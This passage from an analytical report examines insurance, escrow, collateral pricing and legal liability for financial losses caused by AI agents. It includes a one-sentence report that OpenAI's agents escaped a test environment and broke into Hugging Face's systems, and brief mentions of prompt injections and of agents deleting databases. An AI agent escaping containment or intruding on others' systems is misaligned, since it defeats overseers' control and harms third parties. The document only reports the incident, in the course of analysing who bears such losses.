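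4. Software releases the $10. The provider makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt.
5. The evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement.

The table shows what each party gains or loses, assuming that a failure destroys the whole $10 and that the collateral counts towards the coverage limit.

| Outcome | Andy | Provider | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange succeeds | Pays $2.20 | Gains $2.00 | Gains $0.20 |
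| It fails, with cover up to $10 | Loses $0.20 | Loses $1.00 | Loses $8.80 |
| It fails, with cover up to $5 | Loses $5.20 | Loses $1.00 | Loses $3.80 |
| The provider refuses to post collateral, Andy goes ahead anyway, and it fails | Loses $10.00, and perhaps the premium | No change | May keep the premium |

In a fully covered failure, Andy gets his $2 fee back from escrow, $1 from the provider's collateral and $9 from the underwriter.

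If the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel before his $10 leaves the account, or sign an override and go ahead without cover. By then he has already paid the premium. The agreement determines whether he gets it back if he cancels, but the standard has no refund rule for a user who goes ahead. The standard's formal definition of cover requires only the underwriter's approval and the premium. Andy would therefore still be insured under that definition, although elsewhere in the paper he counts as uninsured. Anyone who implements the standard will need to fix both problems.

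The example also omits an exchange rate. Andy's agreement specifies the amount, the account and the deadline, so a provider that made the exchange at a terrible rate would meet every stated term and collect its fee.

### How much collateral and premium to charge

The standard leaves pricing to the underwriter. For their simulation, Hua and colleagues use two formulas:

collateral = M / (1 + e^(−s(p − m)))

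premium = p × (M − collateral) × (1 + λ)

M is the amount at risk, and p is the underwriter's estimate of the failure probability. The midpoint m is the failure probability at which the provider must post half of M as collateral, and the steepness s controls how quickly the required collateral rises near m. The loading λ is the underwriter's margin for costs, profit and bad luck.

Suppose a job puts $1,000 at risk, with an estimated failure probability of 0.15, a midpoint of 0.20, a steepness of 10 and a loading of 0.2. The exponent is −10 × (0.15 − 0.20) = 0.5, and e^0.5 is about 1.65, so the collateral is $1,000 / (1 + 1.65), or about $378. The underwriter could lose the remaining $622. Its expected loss is 15% of this, about $93, and the loading raises the premium to about $112.

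| Estimated failure probability | Collateral | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $130 | $10 |
| 5% | $182 | $49 |
| 15% | $378 | $112 |
| 30% | $731 | $97 |
| 50% | $953 | $28 |

A provider that fails half the time is cheaper to insure than one that fails 15% of the time, because its own collateral covers almost the whole loss. But a provider that knew it failed half the time would expect to lose $476 of collateral per job and would probably refuse. Collateral can therefore keep bad providers out, but it also burdens good ones, since with these settings even a provider that never fails has to post $119.

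### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs involving funds. The average job put about $112 at risk and the failure probability averaged 15%, so without protection users would expect to lose about $84,000 in total.

When the underwriter knew each provider's true failure probability and added no loading, users took cover on 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. With a loading of 100%, users took cover on only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter gained the most, $9,431, with a loading of 60%.

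An underwriter needs a positive loading, as the researchers conclude, but the $1,412 deficit they base this on is weak evidence for it. Without a loading, the underwriter should roughly break even on average, and with collateral set as in the $1,000 example, luck alone would typically move the result of one run by about $2,000 in either direction.

Misjudging risk did far more damage. An underwriter that missed all of the true risk estimated every failure probability as zero, so it charged no premium and ended at −$67,483. Users took this free cover on 82% of jobs. In the simulation, users' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter badly underestimated risk. But the simulation assumes that the underwriter keeps paying claims after its money runs out, so real users could not count on that protection.

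The reported reductions in users' losses also ignore the premium. In the $1,000 example, an uninsured user expects to lose $150. The simulation counts an insured user's loss as zero, but that user has paid a $112 premium, so the expected saving is only $38. Even that saving comes from the provider, which can expect to lose $57 of its collateral per job. If the provider raised its fee by $57 to recover that loss, cover would cost the user $169 to avoid an expected loss of $150.

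The simulated users are also risk-neutral by default. They buy cover only if the premium is below their own estimate of the expected loss, so the simulation probably understates adoption among households with their savings at stake.

This assumption also casts doubt on the researchers' explanation of another result. They varied the collateral formula and attributed low adoption to the burden on providers. But adoption was lowest, at 10.6%, with a midpoint of 0.35 and a steepness of 50, settings that require a provider with a 15% failure probability to post only about five cents on a $1,000 job. Adoption was more likely low because, without collateral, the premium is no lower than the expected loss, so the simulated users have no reason to pay it.

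Finally, the simulated providers' decisions to post collateral don't depend on how often they fail. Their chance of posting it falls from 90% to 10% as the requirement rises from nothing to the full amount at risk. In the $1,000 example, about 60% would post it. Users go ahead anyway after half of the refusals, so about a fifth of these jobs would run with no cover.

### Is the protection deterministic?

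Lichtenberg quotes Wenyue Hua as saying that the standard makes user protection "deterministic, not probabilistic." This is true only of the last step, when fixed rules determine who owes what after the evaluator has ruled that a covered failure occurred and the parties have established the loss. Andy gets his $10 back only if he bought cover, the policy includes this kind of failure, the evaluator recognises it, and the underwriter has the money. If evaluators recognise 95% of covered failures and underwriters pay 99% of valid claims, insured users are paid for about 94% of covered failures.

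The payout is min(L, limit), where L is the loss, so the user still bears any loss above the coverage limit.

An underwriter could remove the risk of insolvency by locking up enough money to pay every claim at once. The standard allows a vault for this purpose but doesn't require one, probably because it would be expensive. For 1,000 jobs like the $1,000 example, the underwriter would lock up $622,000 but expect to pay out only about $93,000. If it locks up less, users depend on its estimate of how many jobs will fail together.

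The simulation can't test the evaluator, because it assumes that everyone learns the true outcome of each job.

### Who judges the work

Escrow can follow its rules and still pay for bad work. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* using ERC-8183, a draft standard for escrowed jobs on the Ethereum blockchain. Providers had to compute a document's digital fingerprint, a task whose answers software can check. When a designated evaluator had the final say, escrow paid for all 12 wrong answers and only 8 of the 16 right ones. When code checked the answers and providers could start the check themselves, escrow paid for all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The researchers chose situations that would expose weaknesses, such as an evaluator that never responds, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often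 they do.

Many tasks have no such check, so someone has to judge the work. Sun and colleagues therefore had 14 language models judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. By the human ratings, 48 answers were good enough to pay for and 72 were not. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Judge | Bad answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
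|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The researchers then passed the judgements through real escrow software. All 3,840 settlements followed the judge's decision exactly, including the wrong ones. Most of the judges were small models. Stronger ones would probably judge better, but the settlements would still be no more accurate than the judgements.

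Requiring approval from a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, as well as Qwen3.5 9B reduced the number of bad answers approved only from 19 to 17, and those two were blocked only because Gemma gave no usable vote on them. Extra judges add little when they share errors. If the errors of n judges have correlation ρ, the group is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two.

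An evaluator may also be dishonest. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that a provider could bribe the evaluator or secretly control it. One remedy is for evaluators to post a bond that they lose for a false approval. Sun and colleagues calculate that this deters bribery if each bond exceeds g / (tq), where g is the attacker's gain, t is the number of approvals needed, and q is the chance that an evaluator loses its bond for a false approval. With a $1,000 gain, one approval needed and a 10% chance of losing the bond, the bond must exceed $10,000. For subjective work, it may be impossible to prove that an approval was false, in which case a bond of any size would fail to deter bribery. Evaluators who lose money only for wrong approvals also have a reason to reject good work.

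Andy's exchange is an easier case, because code can compare the bank's receipt with the agreement. Ciliberto and colleagues extend such checks to any condition that someone can state formally. In their travel contract, the agency's agent collects its payment without the family's approval by submitting a machine-checked proof that it has met the terms. Such a proof can't show that a legal letter was well written.

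### Live escrow and rival designs

Hua and colleagues have released the standard as open source, but their evidence comes from simulated jobs. The escrow part already exists. Virtuals, where one of the standard's authors works, runs the Agent Commerce Protocol. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) traced this protocol on the blockchain network Base in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* A client's payment goes into a shared escrow contract, the provider does the job, and an evaluator may check it. The contract then pays the provider, minus fees, or refunds the client if the job fails or expires. This resembles the fee track, but it doesn't insure money that the client hands over for the task.

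*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) adapts escrow to refundable purchases that a seller fulfils later, such as bookings. The company XDC AI operates the reference deployment. The seller's own booking or order system determines whether the seller delivered and how much the buyer can get back, and an arbiter for disputes is optional. Using the seller's system is cheaper than hiring an evaluator, but a buyer without an arbiter has to trust the seller's records.

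Other designs make the provider back its promises with its own money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes one. A provider might promise that its email agent will write only to listed addresses, and set aside 1 ether (a cryptocurrency) to pay 0.1 ether for each proven violation. Software records the agent's tool calls. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier runs a fixed check on the record. If the provider doesn't produce a valid record within three days, the user wins the claim.

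The team ran 16 test claims on Base's live network, where recording a session cost less than a cent. They also applied the checks to runs from three benchmarks. The checks found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after the team improved the records. On one benchmark, they caught over 90% of successful prompt injections. In customer service, they caught fewer than 20% of the runs with violations when using the original records. Customers there often gave permission in ordinary conversation, which the checks couldn't read.

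The improved checks also raised a false alarm in 7.4% of runs without a violation. At that rate, 1,000 such sessions would produce 74 false alarms. If every affected user filed a claim, the provider would owe 7.4 ether, far more than the 1 ether in its reserve. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and drain the reserve before real users claimed. The payout is a fixed sum, so it may differ greatly from the user's loss.

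*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system, Recourse, that ties payment more closely to the damage. It first tries to repair the harm, for example by restoring a deleted database from a snapshot. It then pays for what remains, up to a cap, from a bond that must cover the largest possible payout. In a synthetic test, adding the payout cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% compared with repair alone. An ordinary escrow company following the same payout rule did equally well, so the blockchain didn't reduce losses, but it does prevent the operator from simply refusing to pay.

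Recourse depends on someone challenging false claims, and losses in the test rose about fivefold when nobody did. Recourse also excludes data leaks and irreversible transfers, because nobody can repair them or reliably measure the harm in advance. These exclusions make its promises more credible but leave users unprotected against many of the losses they most want covered.

### The pricing problem

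Hua and colleagues acknowledge many of these difficulties, but argue that the bottleneck is risk modelling, not settlement. An underwriter that overestimates risk demands needless collateral from good providers, and it goes bankrupt if it underestimates risk. Their simulation supports their argument, but it assumed a perfect evaluator, so it could hardly have shown settlement to be the bottleneck.

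Rare failures are hard to price, because an agent that passes 3,000 tests might fail once in 10,000 tasks or once in 1,000. For a task that puts $50,000 at risk, the premium before collateral and loading should be $5 at the lower failure rate and $50 at the higher one.

Public reviews of agents cannot replace tests. ERC-8004, a registry on several blockchains, lets clients rate the agents they have used. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake identities among 90.6% of reviewers on the Base blockchain, where posting a review typically cost about a quarter of a cent. The registry also averages scores with no practical limit on their size, so one extreme score could reduce the average of an agent with 1,552 near-perfect reviews to zero. The simulated users, by contrast, judged each provider from 100 genuine past jobs.

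Underwriters in the older industries that Hua and colleagues take as models have better information. In construction, a surety company can examine a contractor's accounts and past projects before selling a performance bond, which pays the client if the contractor doesn't finish the job. The surety can usually recover what it pays from the contractor. Under the standard, an agent's underwriter has only the collateral to rely on.

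In derivatives markets, a clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and pays if one of them defaults. It takes a deposit, called margin, from each trader, sets the amount using long price records, and demands more as the trader's losses grow. The standard, by contrast, fixes the collateral before the job starts. An agent's underwriter would also have to cover mistakes such as buying the wrong thing, which a clearinghouse doesn't cover.

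Researchers have started to work on pricing. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to turn records of an agent's behaviour and what its customer has at stake into the loss estimates an insurer needs. Chandler Fang of t54, a co-author of the standard, told Lichtenberg that their paper was a first step and that risk models for different uses should follow.

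## Insurance and liability for losses caused by agents

The Agentic Risk Standard proposes that firms arrange an underwriter for each job. A firm that hasn't done this has to look for someone to pay after a loss. For example, if its agent pays $40,000 on a $400 invoice and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the difference, the firm could claim on its existing insurance, sue the company that provided the agent, or ask its bank for the money back.

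### Policies that don't mention AI

Insurers call coverage silent when a policy doesn't mention AI but its general terms cover a loss caused by an agent. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may cover business lost when an AI logistics platform fails. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Customers pay nothing extra for silent coverage, but an insurer that never charged for the risk has good reason to dispute a claim.

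An insurer that notices the risk can add an exclusion, which removes AI losses from the policy. It can instead add a sublimit, so that a policy with a $1 million limit pays at most, say, $50,000 for AI losses. Or it can sell affirmative coverage, charging a premium to cover AI losses specified in the policy.

In January 2026, three standard insurance exclusions for generative AI became available in the United States. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, wrote them, and many American insurers use its wording. All three apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a firm injures someone, damages their property or, for instance, libels them. The broadest excludes all such claims arising from generative AI, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big "I", an association of insurance agents. A narrower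 form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes injury and damage caused by a firm's products and completed work. The third excludes only libel and similar claims. The definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", which includes every agent built on a language model.

General liability insurance wouldn't have covered the $40,000 payment even without these exclusions, because the mistake didn't injure anyone or damage anyone's property.

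It is also unclear how many policies contain the new AI exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. A filed exclusion isn't necessarily in any policy, however, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited. It advises firms to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or data, which can also defeat an AI claim. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, an AI insurer that sells cover for what the new exclusions remove, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that the extent of their use might not be known for some time, although it also quoted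 a forecast of rapid adoption. Warnings about a sudden loss of cover therefore look overblown for now, but they could still prove right as firms renew their policies.

Some insurers word their exclusions much more broadly. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the customer's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Under that wording, an accountant who gave bad tax advice could lose cover because they had used a chatbot to edit the email.

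Crawford, who represents policyholders, argues in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) that insurers would not exclude AI losses unless existing policies covered them. That does not necessarily follow, since an insurer may add an exclusion just to remove doubt. His point that courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer is stronger.

Cyber insurance is more relevant to agents, and it may treat the victim of an incident and the agent's operator differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a typical cyber policy covers the victim of unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The operator may have no cover for the victim's claim, because its cyber policy doesn't automatically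 include attacks on others and its professional liability policy will generally require a wrongful act by the operator.

### What AI policies cover and refuse

A new policy from the insurer Cowbell comes closest to covering the $40,000 payment. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy applies when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval or produces inaccurate output, among other triggers. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy will be available from 1 January 2027 and can cover misdirected transactions and runaway charges for using AI. Whether a payment to the right supplier for the wrong amount counts as misdirected depends on the policy's definitions.

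Cowbell sells this policy on a non-admitted basis, which gives it more freedom over wording and price. Non-admitted status also means the state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails generally won't help the customer.

According to Big "I", Testudo's planned policy would cover claims made against a firm by others, including claims for financial loss caused by an AI error. The $40,000 is the firm's own loss, so this policy wouldn't cover it. Testudo also planned to refuse to insure companies that develop, sell or customise AI systems. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The largest AI companies want to buy billions in cover, but Lewin-Smith says in the same article that nobody sells that much.

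Other policies restrict cover in the small print. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, so a firm that switches to a newer model halfway through the year might lose its cover. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which, taken literally, would exclude every agent built on a language model.

An insurer's payout can also depend on whether the policy counts related errors as one claim or several. Suppose an agent misreads a supplier's currency and overpays 40 invoices by $5,000 each, and the firm must bear the first $10,000 of every claim. The insurer pays $190,000 if the policy treats the mistakes as one claim, but nothing if it treats them as 40. A similar question arose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.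 Trout and colleagues want policies to specify in advance which AI errors count together as one claim.

Most companies haven't bought AI insurance policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose startup sells insurers evidence about AI risks and whom Hinton (2026) interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that another startup, Harbor, has raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents at runtime, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk.

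### Could insurers offer billions by 2030?

In their July 2026 blueprint, Trout and colleagues propose that large firms buy a coverage tower, in which several insurers each take a layer of the loss and each layer pays once the one below runs out. Twenty layers of $50 million would provide $1 billion in coverage. They think this could work if the industry cooperates.

One obstacle is that insurers usually set prices from past claims, which go out of date quickly for agents. The blueprint cites evidence that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, those tasks would be eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. Claims can take another year or more to influence prices, and by the end of that second year the tasks would be 64 times as long. Longer tasks aren't necessarily riskier, but firms give more capable agents different work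 and wider permissions, so old claims may involve jobs that few agents still do.

The blueprint would have insurers test agents regularly and track how much customers use them. Tests are better than past claims for estimating common failures, but they are little help in estimating the rare, expensive ones. Nuclear insurers faced a similar lack of data in the 1970s and estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. A later study found the insurers' estimate roughly right. This precedent is encouraging, although agents change every few months, much more often than reactor designs.

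Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses from the average breach. Trout and colleagues blame insurers for not sharing data and for failing to agree on policy wording and minimum security requirements. They want insurers to share data on AI incidents from the start, but concede that each has a commercial reason not to, which makes the 2030 date look optimistic.

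The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would profit if firms and insurers followed the blueprint's advice. The company also maintains a certification standard for agents, and the blueprint discloses the conflict of interest when it compares that standard with three others. The blueprint includes the company's estimate that about $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. The company took a forecast of AI's effect on the economy and changed a score for national readiness from 0.77 to either 0.71 or 0.79. The estimate deserves particular suspicion because the company chose those changes itself and the calculation doesn't measure the effect of insurance.

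The blueprint also contains evidence that the danger per use is falling. From 2023 to 2025, reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold annually, so incidents per use fell by around 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst losses are getting bigger, which matters more to an insurer than the average rate.

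### Failures that hit every customer at once

Insurance normally works because customers have accidents at different times, so an insurer with many customers can predict its total claims quite well. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Trout and colleagues cite. A faulty update from any one of them could cause losses for thousands of customers in the same week.

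Suppose each customer has a 2% chance of losing $50,000 in an ordinary year, so the average loss is $1,000. Once in 100 years, on average, a faulty update makes every customer lose $50,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for the variance of the average loss per customer as the number of customers grows without limit:

variance → q(1 − q)(s − m)²

Here q is the chance of the shared failure, s is the average loss in a year when it happens, and m is the average loss in other years. In this example the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × ($50,000 − $1,000)². Its square root, the standard deviation, is about $4,875. The table shows how much the average loss typically varies for each number of customers.

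| Customers | Standard deviation without the shared failure | Standard deviation with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,000 | $8,502 |
| 100 | $700 | $4,925 |
| 10,000 | $70 | $4,876 |
| 1,000,000 | $7 | $4,875 |

If customers' losses are independent, insuring a hundred times as many customers makes the average loss ten times as predictable. But going from 100 customers to a million hardly helps if the same failure can cause losses for many of them at once.

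If an insurer charges 10,000 customers $2,000 each, it collects $20 million. That covers the $10 million of claims in an ordinary year, but a faulty update that affects every customer causes $500 million of claims. Without other money, the insurer can pay only 4 cents per dollar of claims. With a million customers, it collects $2 billion and owes $50 billion, so it can still pay only 4 cents per dollar. Even if the update affects only one customer in ten, the claims are two and a half times the premiums.

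Capping how much each agent can lose helps much more. With a $500 cap, the same update costs 10,000 customers at most $5 million in total.

According to the blueprint, most developers keep a second provider's model ready in case the first fails. This helps in an outage, but not when the first model keeps running and makes expensive mistakes, because nothing triggers the switch. For now, insurers protect themselves with low limits and by excluding failures that start with the model provider. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions, including for hallucinations in the underlying model. That would keep insurers solvent, but it would also remove coverage for many of the mistakes customers want to insure against. It could also lead to long disputes, since an investigator may have to rerun the agent's prompts on the bare model to find out whether the provider or the customer was at fault.

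### Pricing by task trace

Users of the same model run different risks, which a single premium would ignore. An agent's command to delete a database may cost the owner nothing in a test system but could be ruinous in a bank's live system. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes pricing each job by the customer, the task and the trace, which is the record of the agent's tool calls. Fixed rules convert these into an expected loss, based on how reversible each action is, how much it could affect, and what the customer's assets are worth.

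In simulated jobs, a flat price was wrong by $17,700 on average, and the trace-based price by $569. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. If the overcharged customers left, the average risk of those who stayed would rise, and so would the price.

The simulation calculated losses with a formula that uses the trace, so a price that also uses the trace was almost bound to be closer, which makes the improvement less impressive. On 5,000 real runs by coding agents, the risk score distinguished bad runs from good ones only modestly well, scoring 0.64 on the standard measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

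Better pricing also didn't reduce the worst losses, because a premium transfers a loss to the insurer without preventing it. To prevent losses, the researchers used the trace to decide when to pause an agent for review or move it to a sandbox. Like a user's own checks, these interventions are worthwhile only when they save more than they cost, which depends on how much is at stake.

On 1,000 real coding traces, these controls cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (CVaR) by 72%, to about $3,100. They required a review in 18.8% of runs, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that did equally well. But the researchers estimated the losses from public incidents and assumed how much of each loss a control would prevent. If reviewers miss as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did, the real reduction would be much smaller.

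The method requires the agent to have a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. The paper proves that the number of past jobs an insurer needs grows with the number of features it must track in each trace. An agent that only pays invoices has few tools and can fail in few ways. A general assistant might pay an invoice and then rewrite a database, and the insurer would learn little about one job from the other. The researchers therefore consider general-purpose agents uninsurable as such, though a firm could insure particular roles that it gives them.

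To stay solvent, the simulated insurer had to charge for tail losses even when its trace-based prices were good. With a heavy charge, premiums covered claims and costs in about 80% of cases, but fewer customers bought cover.

### Suing the company behind the agent

A person harmed by a company's agent can seek compensation from the company even if it has no insurance. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to give him the reduction because its policy didn't allow this. The correct rule was on another page of its website, and the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

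British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay about CA$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply at least as well to an agent that a company allows to make promises to customers.

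The company may then be unable to recover the money from the model's provider. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* notes that providers often disclaim consequential damages, which are losses that result from a failure, such as lost business, rather than the value of the service itself. Software contracts also commonly cap the provider's total liability at the fees paid over the past year. If the firm in the invoice example pays $100 a month, such a cap would limit its claim to $1,200, or 3% of the $40,000. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but small ones usually have to accept the standard contract. A small company can therefore be fully liable to its own customers for a mistake and recover almost nothing from the provider.

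### What payment law covers

Banks have to refund many unauthorised payments, but they can treat an agent's mistake like a purchase by someone who borrowed the customer's card. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers when someone else moves their money without authority. It doesn't cover transfers by someone the consumer gave access to the account, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. It is less clear whether the regulation applies when a prompt injection makes the agent pay a thief. Regulation E doesn't protect businesses, so it wouldn't help the firm in the invoice example.

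When the protection applies, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate, and if it needs longer, it must usually return the money provisionally.

Refund rights in European law also depend on consent. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The directive also gives customers eight weeks to ask for a refund if they authorised a card payment without fixing the exact amount and the shop took more than they could reasonably have expected. This rule might cover an agent that overpaid for a hotel, but not one that sent a bank transfer to the wrong person.

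### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't careless. It explicitly covers software and AI systems. It is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law, so the details may differ between countries.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and pure economic loss, which means losing money without any injury or damage to property or data.

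If a defective agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may be able to claim the cost of recovering them. The directive gives no claim to a company that loses its customer database, as PocketOS did, or to a household whose agent sends its savings to a fraudster. They would need to rely on contract law, payment law or proof of negligence. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

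Where the directive does apply, manufacturers can't use their terms of service to avoid liability. Claimants still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. This should help people harmed by AI systems, since few of them could explain why a model made a particular mistake. But not every mistake is a defect. A manufacturer could argue that users should expect an agent to make occasional errors, and courts will have to decide how many errors make an agent defective.

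### From a legal right to a payment

The Air Canada passenger had a simple case and a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but he still waited more than a year after buying his ticket for a ruling that awarded him CA$812. Claims over an agent's actions will often be harder to prove, because the evidence may be spread across the records of the user, the software developer and the model provider. An insurer can also take months to investigate a claim and then reject it under an exclusion.

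Suppose the firm in the invoice example has a 60% chance of winning back its $40,000 and must spend an unrecoverable $15,000 on lawyers. On average its claim is worth $24,000 minus $15,000, or $9,000, and the money may take two years to collect. If the claim is against the bankrupt supplier, the firm may collect only a few cents per dollar even if it wins in full. A firm that needed the $40,000 for this month's wages would still have to borrow it.
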